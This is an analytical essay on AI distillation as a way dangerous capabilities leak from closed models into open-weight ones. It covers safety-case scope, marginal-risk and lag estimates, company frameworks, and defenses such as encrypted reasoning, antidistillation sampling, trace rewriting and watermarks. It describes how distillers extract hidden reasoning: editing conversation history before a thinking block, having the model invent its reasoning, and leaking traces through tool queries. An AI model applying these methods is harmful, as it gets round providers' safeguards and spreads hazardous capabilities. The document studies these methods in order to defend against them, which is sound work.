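How much a student model gains from one teacher also depends on what its developer would have used instead. Beren thinks that Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write comparable data, and that they prefer models mainly because people are slower and far more expensive. Lambert mentions open-weight models as a cheaper substitute, since they are now good enough to serve as teachers and the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model than the newest one from Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that lost access to Claude could therefore recover some of the benefit by distilling a model it had downloaded, including one that had been trained on Claude's outputs.

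## Whether a developer must answer for models trained on its outputs

Suppose a company serves a model with good safeguards. A rival trains a student model on the model's outputs and publishes the weights, and someone uses the student in an attack. A court would ask who is to blame. A regulator deciding whether to allow the original launch must instead estimate how much selling access would raise the chance of such an attack. Deciding who is to blame doesn't provide that estimate, because a company can be blameless for a harm that its launch made more likely.

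Developers write safety cases mainly to support launch decisions. There are four main views on how much a safety case must cover.

### The safety case stops at the deployment

The simplest argument keeps other companies' models out of the safety case altogether:

1. A safety case covers harm that the deployed system causes.
2. A student model is a separate system. Another company decided to train it, how much safety training to give it and whether to publish it.
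3. When someone freely and knowingly does something harmful, the responsibility is theirs, and whoever supplied the means is not answerable.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse most openly malicious cyber requests, and Moonshot removed security material before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The teacher's developer had no say in either decision. The argument also allows that developer to complete its safety case, because the case covers only a system the developer can test.

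Developers' safety arguments cover free choices by other people, such as a customer who plans an attack with a chatbot or a thief who steals the weights. The example by Clymer and colleagues is almost entirely about what customers might choose to do. The third premise would make this coverage unnecessary, because it implies that a developer's responsibility ends when someone else makes a free choice.

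The distiller builds a new model, whereas the customer and the thief use the developer's own. A defender of the boundary can point to this difference, but it matters less than it seems because the distiller's requests, like the customer's, pass through the developer's servers. The developer chooses which accounts to serve and whether to show reasoning traces, and it can ban a suspicious account. It loses control once it has sent the answers, just as it does once a thief has the weights.

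Foreseeability is a better test than independence because we expect companies to plan for other people's choices when they can foresee them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes reasoning traces as "a prime target" for distillers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported campaigns against their models, so none of them could now call distillation a surprise. The danger of the resulting student model was harder to foresee, and in 2024 a developer could reasonably have assumed that harmless answers would teach only harmless skills. Results from Kaunismaa and colleagues and from Anthropic's research have since made that assumption hard to defend.

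Separate safety cases can also miss harm that two companies produce together. The teacher's developer can show that its customers are under control, and the student's developer can show that its model adds little to what is already public, without either of them estimating that harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) conclude in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that "individually testing models for misuse is inadequate", because models that are each safe can be dangerous together. They studied attackers who use several models at once, not attackers who train one model on another's outputs, but their general point also applies to distillation.

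The boundary argument is a good account of who is to blame. It also justifies a narrow claim, such as "our customers cannot use this model to make a nerve agent", but not the broader claim that launching the model is safe, because the expected harm is no lower when a rival is to blame for it.

### Only the marginal risk counts

A more moderate view holds a developer responsible for a student model trained on its outputs, but only for the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the developer adds to what the world would face anyway. A rival that trains on a leading model's outputs has its own base model, staff and chips, and would have made some progress without those outputs.

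It helps to measure that difference in time. Let $t_1$ be the month in which an open-weight model reaches some dangerous capability with the help of the teacher's outputs, and $t_0$ the later month in which one would have got there without them. If $h(t)$ is the expected harm per month while the capability is public, leakage adds

$$\Delta=\int_{t_1}^{t_0}h(t)\,dt.$$

If, hypothetically, the outputs make the capability public in month 4 instead of month 10, the developer answers for six months of harm, but not for harm after month 10, when the capability would have been public anyway. The harm may be worse in those six months than in later months because defenders will have had less time to prepare.

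Developers have moved towards this view. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its competitors did. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own. It argues that if only careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

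The obvious difficulty is that nobody observes $t_0$, and benchmark scores cannot reveal it. DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning alone is informative only because DeepSeek trained both versions and published the scores. The developer of the teacher model would also be producing the estimate, and it has an interest in a small one when it seeks permission to launch. (When it lobbies for action against distillers, its interest runs the other way.)

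This uncertainty calls for wide error bars, but it doesn't justify leaving the estimate out. The uplift calculation in the first section already depends on the number of attackers and the damage they would do, which are at least as hard to estimate. A developer could also repeat DeepSeek's comparison using its own models, training one student with their outputs and another without.

A second difficulty would remain even if everyone knew $t_0$. Suppose three companies sell similar models, and the outputs of any one of them would have brought the dangerous capability forward by the same six months. If any one company withdraws its model, the rival can use the other two and nothing changes, so each company's marginal contribution is zero. Each can truthfully report that it added no risk, even though together they brought the capability forward by six months.

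Game theorists often divide such a total using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each company adds when it enters the market, taken over every possible order of entry. Here the first company to enter adds six months and the others add nothing. Each company comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets two months. This figure divides responsibility among the companies but doesn't predict what would happen if one of them withdrew. The correct prediction for a company deciding alone is zero, while the relevant figure for a regulator with authority over all three is six months. Much of the disagreement over marginal risk is therefore about whose decision is being considered.

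Leakage can also raise the baseline against which a new deployment's risk is judged, as in the uplift formula. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to treat a deployment's marginal risk as low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. If one of those models was trained on Gemini's outputs, that earlier leakage would make Google's next launch easier to approve.

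Fixed baselines would prevent this, and developers already use them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a dangerous level of help with known biological threats relative to the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. All three developers use these baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous, but when deciding how much protection it needs, they allow themselves to consider what competitors have released since.

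### What many people can use will become public

A more pessimistic argument does not depend on knowing how much distillation contributes:

1. Whatever capability a company sells widely, open-weight models will reach within months, whether through distillation or through their developers' own work.
2. Nobody can recall published weights or keep safeguards attached to them.
3. An argument based on safeguards therefore expires when open-weight models catch up, and after that only weights-level claims still hold.

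Researchers have measured only the premise about timing. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its combined index of capability. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open-weight models have not been catching up on this measure.

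Both estimates imply that closed models gain about two points a month. SCSP scores Anthropic's Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. At that pace, the 5-point gap equals roughly two and a half months, although the uncertainty in each score could change this a good deal.

Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the real lag. DeepSeek's V3 had a similar lag. According to SemiAnalysis, it matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

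None of these figures measures dangerous capabilities specifically. Kimi K3 was far behind the American models at developing exploits in July 2026, but its successor had closed much of the gap by October. General indexes may therefore overstate how soon a particular dangerous skill becomes public, and then understate how quickly a developer closes the gap with more training.

The lag corresponds to $t_1$, the time at which open-weight models catch up in the actual world, where some of their developers distill. It would presumably be longer if none of them did, but no one knows by how much, so the lag also doesn't measure leakage.

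Even if every capability eventually becomes public, delaying its spread is useful. Suppose defenders with early access to a strong model can fix half of the remaining serious flaws in important software every two months. A quarter of the flaws would remain after four months, and about 3% after ten. This rate is invented and optimistic, but it shows why the length of the delay could matter more than whether the capability ever spreads. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which advances in AI give defenders an advantage that may be temporary.

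The value of a delay depends on the threat. Google recommends only moderate security for models that could assist cyberattacks, partly because automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage if the weights leaked. For biological and similar weapons, it cites the difficulty of building defenses. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can easily take longer than four months, so the pessimistic argument is stronger for biology than for software.

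Software defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. A fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so defenders keep their advantage only if users install the fix quickly.

Distilled models also rarely catch up completely. If a student recovers 40% of the gap in a hazardous domain, the remaining 60% may decide whether an attack succeeds when the task has one very hard step. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep reaching new tasks. The safeguards on the leading closed models therefore always protect some capabilities that nobody can download. A developer that dropped those safeguards because all capabilities eventually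 spread would lose this protection without gaining anything in return.

A stricter version of the argument would have companies sell widely only what they could safely publish. OpenAI could hardly sell Astra under that rule. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same ability helps the people who maintain those systems, and withholding the model from everyone would deprive them of that help during the months when it is most useful. The rule would do less harm if it still let a company serve such a model to a small group of vetted defenders, and distillation is also harder when customers are fewer and better known.

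### A leakage claim with an expiry date

The remaining view keeps the safeguards argument and adds an explicit claim about leakage over a stated period. A developer might claim, for example, that for the next three months, training on its model's outputs will not enable any publicly available model to guide a novice through making a particular class of weapon. The case for this view starts from three points: safeguards reduce harm by the developer's own customers, distillation is a foreseeable way around them, and a developer can make a rough forecast for a few months but cannot give a permanent assurance.

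A date makes the claim testable, because anyone can check after the three months whether such a model has appeared. It also gives the developer a reason to revise the safety case. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and if open-weight models trail by four months on average, one may match the models in a report before the next report is due. The developer should not use the average lag to set the safety case's expiry date, since some models will trail by less.

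Critics can object that no developer has the evidence to support such a claim today, so requiring one would not make anyone safer. A strict regulator would have to refuse every launch, and the public would lose the benefits of better models while rivals went on training from other sources. A lenient regulator would accept a reassuring paragraph that developers copied from one safety case to the next.

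A developer can make a safety case without claiming that leakage is small. It could estimate that selling a model will bring some public capability forward by two months, and argue that the benefits justify this. Anthropic already commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so leakage would be one more risk to include. A regulator could act on an honest estimate, even a very uncertain one, by asking for tighter access or warning the people who would have to deal with the consequences. If the safety case leaves leakage out, the regulator in effect has to assume that it is zero.

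Reassessment at the expiry date can achieve less here than it does for ordinary safeguards, because a developer that discovers a jailbreak can repair the classifier or take the model offline, but it cannot recall a dangerous student model. Discovering a dangerous student is useful mainly for the next launch, when the developer decides who gets access and how much of the reasoning to reveal. The developer therefore has to make the claim before the launch.

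Of the four views, this one fits a launch decision best. Under it, a developer can measure marginal risk, provided the baseline is fixed, and can use the lag of open-weight models to decide how long the claim should last. It also leaves the courts to decide who is to blame.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

The three largest American developers each publish a framework for managing the most severe risks. These frameworks determine which routes to harm each company has committed to assess.

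| Framework | Routes to misuse | Outsiders training on outputs | Effect of competitors' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Use of its products; theft of weights | Only in the list of past changes | If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and an oversight trust must approve |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Malicious users of a deployment; theft of weights | No mention | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |
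| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Use of deployed or stolen models | No mention | Can count towards accepting a launch |

Until October 2024, Anthropic's lower security standard, ASL-2, included a commitment to protect against distillation attacks. Anthropic removed it, saying that the models stored under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to require it, but that "distillation remains a concern for more capable models". Anthropic began protecting models under a higher standard in May 2025, but its current policy has no equivalent commitment for those more capable models.

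In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic asks developers to argue that people will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A terrorist who downloads a student model is neither using the developer's product nor stealing its weights. For known chemical and biological weapons, the recommendation also covers only individuals and fairly small teams, so it excludes a large company that distills.

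For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's wording is broader and covers any "team of users", including teams backed by major states. A rival that collects answers through the API is such a team, so the wording could arguably cover distillation. It would be strange if Anthropic meant to cover distillation only for these models. The policy also requires Risk Reports to include any other considerations that matter to the analysis, so the company could assess leakage under the current policy. It has good reason to, since it justifies its whole approach by stating that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

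OpenAI's framework mentions "distilled models", but means smaller versions that OpenAI makes itself. These usually need no new safety measures if the original model was below the danger threshold. For a dangerous model, OpenAI writes a report on how severe harm could occur "for the given deployment". The report can claim trust-based access, which means that the people who get access will not use the model dangerously. A company that distilled the model and published a dangerous student model would violate the spirit of that claim, but OpenAI's examples concern customers who cause harm with the original model itself.

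OpenAI's rule on marginal risk is the most detailed of the three. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The rule applies regardless of where the competitor's capability came from, so a student model trained on OpenAI's outputs could trigger it. The rule may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the company's highest cyber threshold.

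Google defines misuse as harm that people cause with "deployed or exfiltrated models", where exfiltrated means stolen. A student model is neither. Yet Google sets its danger thresholds by analyzing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and it had reported a distillation campaign against its own model two months before it published this version of its framework. It also recommends stronger security for models that can speed up AI research, because a thief could use them to build more powerful ones. A distiller can also make progress towards more powerful models, without stealing the weights. Google could easily extend its framework to cover student models, since it already plans to update its safety cases when post-launch monitoring reveals something new.

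All three companies issued these versions after publicly complaining that others had distilled their models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 and published its framework that April. Google and Anthropic both reported distillation campaigns in February 2026 and published their current versions afterward. The companies do ban distillers' accounts and investigate campaigns, but the omissions allow a company to follow its framework fully and approve a model's launch without estimating what other models will learn from it.

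### The safety laws

GovAI notes that company frameworks like these have been a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both, and it shows how one regulated company understands its duties.

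In it, OpenAI commits to assessing "foreseeable and material risks" that its most advanced models could cause severe harm, both while it builds and stores them and once people use them. These include the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Neither phrase requires the attacker to be a customer. If a student model helped with such an attack, a regulator could argue that the teacher had materially contributed by supplying the skills. OpenAI could reply that the contribution was too remote, because another company trained the student and decided to publish it. The outcome would then depend on evidence of how much the student had learned from the teacher.

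OpenAI's four categories of risk under this document are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Distillation is not one of them, and probably should not be, because it is a way for dangerous capabilities to spread rather than a type of harm. It would belong in the analysis of how each risk could arise. OpenAI's description of that analysis does not mention distillation, but it lists market analyses and external research as sources, and either could cover student models.

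OpenAI also notes that the governance framework, unlike its own Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Distillation could weaken such thresholds, because a student that learns partly from a teacher's answers may need less computation to reach the same level of ability, and so may fall below a threshold that its teacher crossed. If the student's developer then has no duty to assess it, the teacher's safety case may be the only document in which anyone would have considered the student.

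The most useful passage for a leakage claim is OpenAI's commitment to record, when deciding whether to launch a model, why it considers the risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". One such condition is the release of an unprotected model that learned a dangerous skill from OpenAI's outputs. By its own wording, OpenAI should therefore describe that possibility before it launches a model whose safety depends on controlled access.

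## Withholding reasoning and altering answers

A developer that wants to claim leakage is low can have its API leave out the text that would teach a student model most, or alter the text so that it makes poor training data. Both changes also affect customers who do not intend to train a model.

### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

Developers usually withhold reasoning traces first, since these are the outputs a student model learns most from. Google still showed customers Gemini's traces when Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, but it soon began hiding them. The likely reason, in Interconnects' view, was fear of distillation. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, returns no readable reasoning by default, but customers can ask for a summary.

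Reasoning is harder to hide when the model runs as an agent, because an agent works better if it can reread its reasoning from earlier turns, and the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic therefore attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to the answer, in a "thinking block". The customer cannot read the block but sends it back with the next request, and Claude then works from the decrypted text.

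A model that can read its earlier reasoning can also repeat it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, explains that a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to print the reasoning inside. Anthropic calls such editing a common and publicly documented technique in distillation campaigns. Encrypting the reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the distiller gets it from Claude's output and doesn't have to break the encryption.

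Anthropic's fix is called preserved thinking. When a customer sends a thinking block back, the API checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, drops the block so that Claude answers without seeing its old reasoning.

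Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can use a block. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from the more advanced Fable 5.1, according to the technical documentation for *Preserved thinking*. This prevents a distiller from using a model with weaker safeguards to extract a stronger model's reasoning. Blocks from some newer models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so a distiller banned by Anthropic cannot easily continue with the saved transcripts in a new account.

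The protection still has gaps. On Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), the check applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but the exemption makes older accounts, and keys stolen from them, more useful to a distiller. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, the check covers every account. Opus 4.8 is not on the list of covered models.

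The check also doesn't stop a customer from adding a new message that asks for the reasoning. Anthropic uses classifiers to counter such requests. A distiller can also ask for a substitute. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from Claude's actual reasoning but could still be useful, just as s1 improved despite wrong solutions in its training data.

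OpenAI has taken similar measures, which it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed, as O'Shei describes. OpenAI also scans the text its models send to tools, because a customer who controls a tool could otherwise have the model put its reasoning in that text, for example in a search query.

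In OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces, twice as many as s1 needed. Making that many attempts without losing the accounts would be difficult, so the success rate means little without knowing how quickly OpenAI bans people who try.

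### Costs to customers

Hidden reasoning makes an agent harder to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them to see what an agent is doing, since the reasoning is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. It could, for example, warn a company that its agent is about to delete a database. The developer can still read the full trace, but it doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to do. Hiding reasoning to reduce leakage can therefore increase another risk that the developer's safety case may have to cover.

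Preserved thinking also breaks some legitimate software. Many agents shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. All of these can now trigger an error. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarize conversations and change tools, both still in beta. Dropping the affected blocks avoids the error, but Claude may then have to redo the work, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of output tokens customers pay for.

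Privacy is a more awkward case. If a customer deletes a password or a patient's name from the history, Anthropic's instructions are to remove every thinking block after the first place it appears, so Claude loses that reasoning too. (The account restriction does have a privacy benefit, because someone who finds a leaked transcript can't use another account to recover the reasoning in it.)

Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its systems refuse as attempts to extract reasoning, even if Claude has produced no output. Anthropic says false positives are rare in this category, but customers whose requests are wrongly refused are still charged.

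### How much summaries hold back

Hiding the full trace is worth these drawbacks only if students trained without it perform much worse. Anthropic trained one student on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of the traces, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software for models to fix. The student with full traces scored 80.4% and the one with summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October post. The student with full traces therefore fixed 43 more bugs.

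To judge the protection, one needs the student's score before training, $b$, which 许's report does not give. The share of the gain that survives summarising is

$$\frac{71.8-b}{80.4-b}.$$

The teacher's score isn't needed, because it would cancel out of the ratio of the two students' $g$ values. With three invented starting scores, the same result looks very different:

| Student's score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain kept |
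|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

The student learned most of what Opus could teach it from the summaries if it started at 40%, but almost none of it if it started at 70%. Training a third student on Opus's answers alone would show whether customers should get even a summary.

O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiments, the advantage of exact traces over summaries lasted through a small amount of reinforcement learning, though a rival would normally do much more of it.

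A shortened reasoning trace can still be useful training data. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two teacher models write about 283,000 correct traces each, then used other models to compress the traces to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length, because long traces take a lot of compute to train on and make student models wordy. They compressed the traces for training, whereas an API provider can write its summaries for human readers and leave out the steps a student model would need.

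### A fall of 90 to 99%

In October, Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested its new defenses had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. That figure counts only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure excludes ordinary answers, which a distiller can still collect and train on, and any extraction that Anthropic fails to notice. The measured number would therefore also fall if distillers switched to a method Anthropic cannot detect.

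Even a 99% reduction can leave a lot of data. The campaigns Anthropic described in September totaled about 190 million exchanges. A 99% reduction would leave about 1.9 million, and a 90% reduction about 19 million. By comparison, DeepSeek distilled R1 into its smaller models with about 800,000 samples, Griot and colleagues had about 283,000 traces from each teacher, and s1 used 1,000.

This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentage applies to reasoning tokens and the 190 million are exchanges, many of which contained no extracted reasoning. If only one in ten did, a 99% reduction would leave 190,000 traces, fewer than Griot and colleagues used but 190 times as many as s1 used. A single agent task can also take dozens of exchanges. At fifty exchanges per task, 1.9 million exchanges are 38,000 tasks. Seven companies would also have to share whatever remained.

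The effect of the reduction depends on how much data a distiller needs. A company that only wants a cold start for reinforcement learning may need just a few thousand good traces, and could still get them. One that wants to imitate Claude across many kinds of long tasks probably needs far more, so the new limits would hurt it much more.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some researchers have tried to keep the reasoning visible but make it bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. At most points in a text, a teacher model has several acceptable next tokens, and the method favors the ones that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

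The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on some task that the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics problems. If the proxy took one training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $x$, its loss would change by

$$\Delta(x)=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big)-\ell(\theta),$$

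where $q_\theta(x)$ is the probability the proxy gives to $x$ after the text so far. A positive $\Delta(x)$ means that training on $x$ does harm. The provider then picks each token with probability

$$P(x)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{T}+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\right).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the teacher's own probability, $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method alters the teacher's sampling. With $\lambda=0$, sampling is unchanged.

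Calculating $\Delta(x)$ directly would mean a separate training step for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small step, $\Delta(x)/\eta$ is approximately $\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)$. The same product gives the rate at which $\log q_\theta(x)$ rises when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases its loss. The provider can therefore compute $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$ once, save a second copy of the proxy with weights $\theta+\epsilon g$, and use

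$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x)-\log q_\theta(x)}{\epsilon}$$

in place of $\Delta(x)$, with the factor $\eta$ absorbed into $\lambda$. The second copy is slightly worse at the task. If it finds a token more probable than the original proxy does, the token gets a bonus. This takes two runs of the proxy per token, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher solving an equation gives "factor" a probability of 0.70, "expand" 0.29 and "zebra" 0.01, and suppose $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −1 for "factor" and +1 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.24, 0.73 and 0.03. The teacher now usually expands the equation, which may be a slower route to the answer, while "zebra" stays rare because its original probability was so low.

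Savani and colleagues tested this method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from R1, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, and it worked even though the student came from a different family than the proxy. The teacher could still get 70% of the problems right when its traces were bad enough to push the student's score below what it was before distillation. Adding random noise by raising the temperature was a much worse defense, because doing the same damage reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

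But a drop to 70% accuracy is a large loss for the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) treats 70% as the lowest acceptable accuracy and puts the drop at 20 points, so the teacher scored about 90% without the defense. The defense triples the teacher's error rate, from about 10% to 30%, and the student loses about 40 points. No company could sell a coding model that made three times as many mistakes as necessary, though a provider could choose a smaller $\lambda$ and accept less protection.

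Accuracy also understates the harm to customers, because the teacher's reasoning can become hard to read even when its answer is right, and customers then lose much of the benefit of seeing it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the method leaves malformed fragments and mixed languages in the reasoning. The paper's own method, CALA, produces a cleaner trace in that example.

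A distiller can also spot visibly damaged traces and filter them out before training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a version that takes detectability into account. Each such requirement makes the task harder, because the trace must now be correct, readable and ordinary in appearance, yet still harmful to learn from.

The most serious problem is that reinforcement learning after distillation can undo these defenses. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this result from an experiment in which a half-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on traces with low, medium and high levels of poisoning and also went through reinforcement learning. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards only attempts that reach the right answer, so a student that sometimes succeeds can unlearn bad habits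 from the traces. The models were tiny, and a large student might behave differently. Still, every serious distiller already uses reinforcement learning, so a defense that works only against plain fine-tuning would not stop the rivals a developer worries about most.

### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can instead let the teacher reason normally and have another program rewrite the trace before the customer sees it. This doesn't reduce the accuracy of the final answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) presents a method called PART, which removes the model's self-talk and reorders its intermediate conclusions. A person can still follow the argument and gets more information than a summary would give.

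A 32-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning rewritten with PART scored 46.8 on AIME 2024 instead of 54.17, a difference of about two problems out of 30. If the student started at 26.7, like the Qwen model behind s1, the rewriting removed about a quarter of its gain from distillation. PART harms honest customers much less than antidistillation sampling does, but it also seems to protect less.

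In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote reasoning traces to make them less useful for training and to plant a watermark that would show up in a student model trained on them.

### Worse answers for suspected accounts

Altering text makes it somewhat less useful to honest customers, so a provider might alter it only for accounts it suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to do this, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. Secretly altering a suspect's answers has an advantage over banning the account, because a distiller who doesn't know the answers are subtly worse may spend weeks training on them instead of opening another account.

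Because most customers are honest, even a low false positive rate can affect many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90% of the distillers. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the upper limit 许 reports for false positives from Anthropic's extraction classifier. The provider would then send worse answers to 900 distillers and 999 honest customers.

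An honest customer can complain about an error message, but may put a subtly wrong answer into a medical device or a payroll system without knowing it is wrong. Altered answers would also reach a reseller's ordinary customers, and people like the Kimi users whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude.

Distillers can test some of the outputs they collect, so they would often discard a deliberately broken program. Altered answers are harder to catch in subjects such as law or medicine, where there is no quick test, but a wrong answer there could do an honest customer great harm. Making the reasoning less informative while keeping the answer correct is much easier to defend, and a provider can do this for suspected accounts without misleading anyone about the facts.

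### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark doesn't make an answer worse for training, but it can help a developer prove later that someone trained on it. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at each position. The teacher slightly favors green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. In ordinary text of $n$ tokens, about half should be green, and the number of green tokens $G$ gives the test score

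$$z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt n/2}.$$

A student that trains on enough of this text picks up a weak preference for the same tokens. Suppose 52% of a student's tokens are green. In 100 tokens, $z$ is 0.4, which could easily happen by chance. In 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The tester has to leave out repeated phrases, since counting the same phrase many times would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

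Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that this works in practice. "Radioactive" refers to the trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it. With access to the student's weights, they could detect this trace even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked, with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it watermarks output from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on certain platforms to mark it as AI-generated. Sonnet's watermark may be missing if a customer changes settings such as the temperature. A watermark that works well for identifying AI-generated text may still be too weak to carry over to a student model trained on the text, particularly if the student's developer paraphrases the text or mixes it with much other data.

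If Fable's answers had carried a suitable watermark in July, Anthropic could have tested Kimi K3's public weights for it, which would have been better evidence than release dates. Even a clear result would not show how the text reached the student. Customers publish Claude's answers on the web, and a rival that trains on web pages could pick up the watermark without using a fraudulent account. And by the time a developer can test a model's published weights, anyone else can download them too.

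## Detecting distillers and restricting access

A watermark is only useful after someone has trained a student model. To stop distillers from collecting the data, a provider has to recognize them while their requests are coming in or limit who can send requests.

### Signals in the traffic

A distiller wants many examples of a few skills, so it tends to send the same kind of request thousands of times with small changes, whereas a company that uses Claude for its own work asks about whatever the work requires. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic responded with "behavioral fingerprinting" classifiers, which look for coordinated patterns and for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

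An account's behavior can also reveal a distiller. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, for heavy use relative to the subscription price, and for traffic on the scale of a large company.

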